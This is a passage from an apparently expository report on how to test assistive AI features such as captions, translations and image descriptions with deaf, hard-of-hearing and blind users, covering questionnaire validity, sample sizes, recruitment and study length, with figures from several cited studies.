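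Delay had the largest effect in the new study. It lowered the quality rating of broadcast captions by 1.4 points, and even a two-second delay lowered the rating of automatic captions by 0.4 points. A feature that holds captions back to check them should therefore be tested with its delay included.

### Questions that can tell good captions from bad

A questionnaire can fail to detect even large differences in quality. *Methods for Evaluation of Imperfect Captioning Tools by Deaf or Hard-of-Hearing Users* (Berke, Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2018) tested seven measures on captions of known quality. In the study, 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, divided into three groups by reading level, watched 12 videos of a mock meeting with captions that had word error rates of about 5%, 15% or 50%. The table shows whether each measure revealed differences between the captions, and whether stronger and weaker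 readers answered differently overall.

| Measure | Strongest readers | Weakest readers | Answers vary with reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you notice errors? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did errors prevent understanding? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the software do a good job? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accuracy on a five-point scale | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Accuracy as a number from 0 to 100 | Yes | No | No |
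| Multiple-choice quiz | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Time taken to answer the quiz | No | No | No |

The five-point accuracy scale worked best overall. The strongest readers noticed roughly twice as many errors as the weakest, so satisfied users may just have missed the errors. Two designs tested on groups with different reading levels are also hard to compare.

The quiz was suitable only for detecting large differences, such as 5% against 50%. Current captioning systems often differ by only a few percentage points, which a quiz would probably not detect unless its answers depended on the misrecognised words.

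A quiz can also be too hard to show whether translation errors matter. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a randomised study in London, gave 121 Bengali- or Sylheti-speaking adults with limited English either a machine or a professional translation of a booklet about cancer treatment. The machine translation had 11 errors that changed the meaning and the professional one had 1, but readers of both were equally likely to understand the aim of the treatment, and only 19 of the 121 did. The result is therefore little evidence that the errors were harmless, because most people couldn't answer the question with either booklet.

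Designers can check their questions before the main test by trying them on texts whose quality is already known. Alonzo, Trussell and colleagues did this with 29 deaf and hard-of-hearing readers in *Methods for Evaluating the Fluency of Automatically Simplified Texts*. Reading speed and judgments of grammar distinguished fluent texts from faulty ones at every reading level, but ratings of readability did so only for stronger readers. A question that gets the same answers for good and bad captions should be left out of the questionnaire.

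### How many people, and for how long

The user in the worked example judged only five wrong readings, so one lucky guess would change the catch rate by 20 percentage points. A test needs about 95 judgments of wrong outputs with the feature and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. That takes 19 people if each judges five wrong outputs in each condition. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with the same probability takes about 385 judgments in each condition, or 77 people. These figures assume that judgments are independent, but some errors are harder to catch and some people are more careful, so the real numbers may be higher.

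Most studies of blind users are much smaller than this. Hong and Kacorri's had 12 participants, who encountered about 86 wrong labels in total. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven blind and low-vision people compared human and automatic audio descriptions of videos and preferred the human version in 15 of 28 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of preference for the human version could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

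Samples are small partly because these users are hard to reach. Kreiss and colleagues note that the crowd platforms researchers use to recruit hundreds of sighted people are inaccessible to blind workers. Thompson and colleagues reached 216 people by travelling to community events and holding video calls to screen out impostors attracted by the payment, but they call such in-person recruiting unsustainable. Designers could share the expense by testing their features on the same panel of users.

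Most of the experiments also lasted a single session. Users may like a feature because it is new, or need weeks to learn what it means. They may also start ignoring a warning after 50 false alarms, which a one-hour test can't reveal.

A few studies ran longer. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues followed blind users for two weeks, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues for ten days, and the Sinhala caption trial lasted five days. In the London booklet study, 91 of the 121 participants completed a follow-up consultation after one to two weeks. Facebook's two-week trial of automatic alt text was far larger, but it measured how easily people interpreted photos, not whether they believed wrong labels. None of these studies tested over months whether a confidence display or a warning helped people make better decisions.

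In the two-week diary study, 20 people got 468 answers. If 5% of a current app's answers were wrong, a group that size would encounter about 23 errors every two weeks, so such a trial would need about 16 weeks to collect 95 errors with a feature and 95 without. The diary method would suit this trial because the app saved each photo with the conversation, so a sighted person could check the answers later. Participants could have the feature in alternate months and record whether they acted on each answer. A designer who can't wait that long could mail test packages to users' homes every few weeks, with known errors among the readings, and check whether users catch fewer of them over time.
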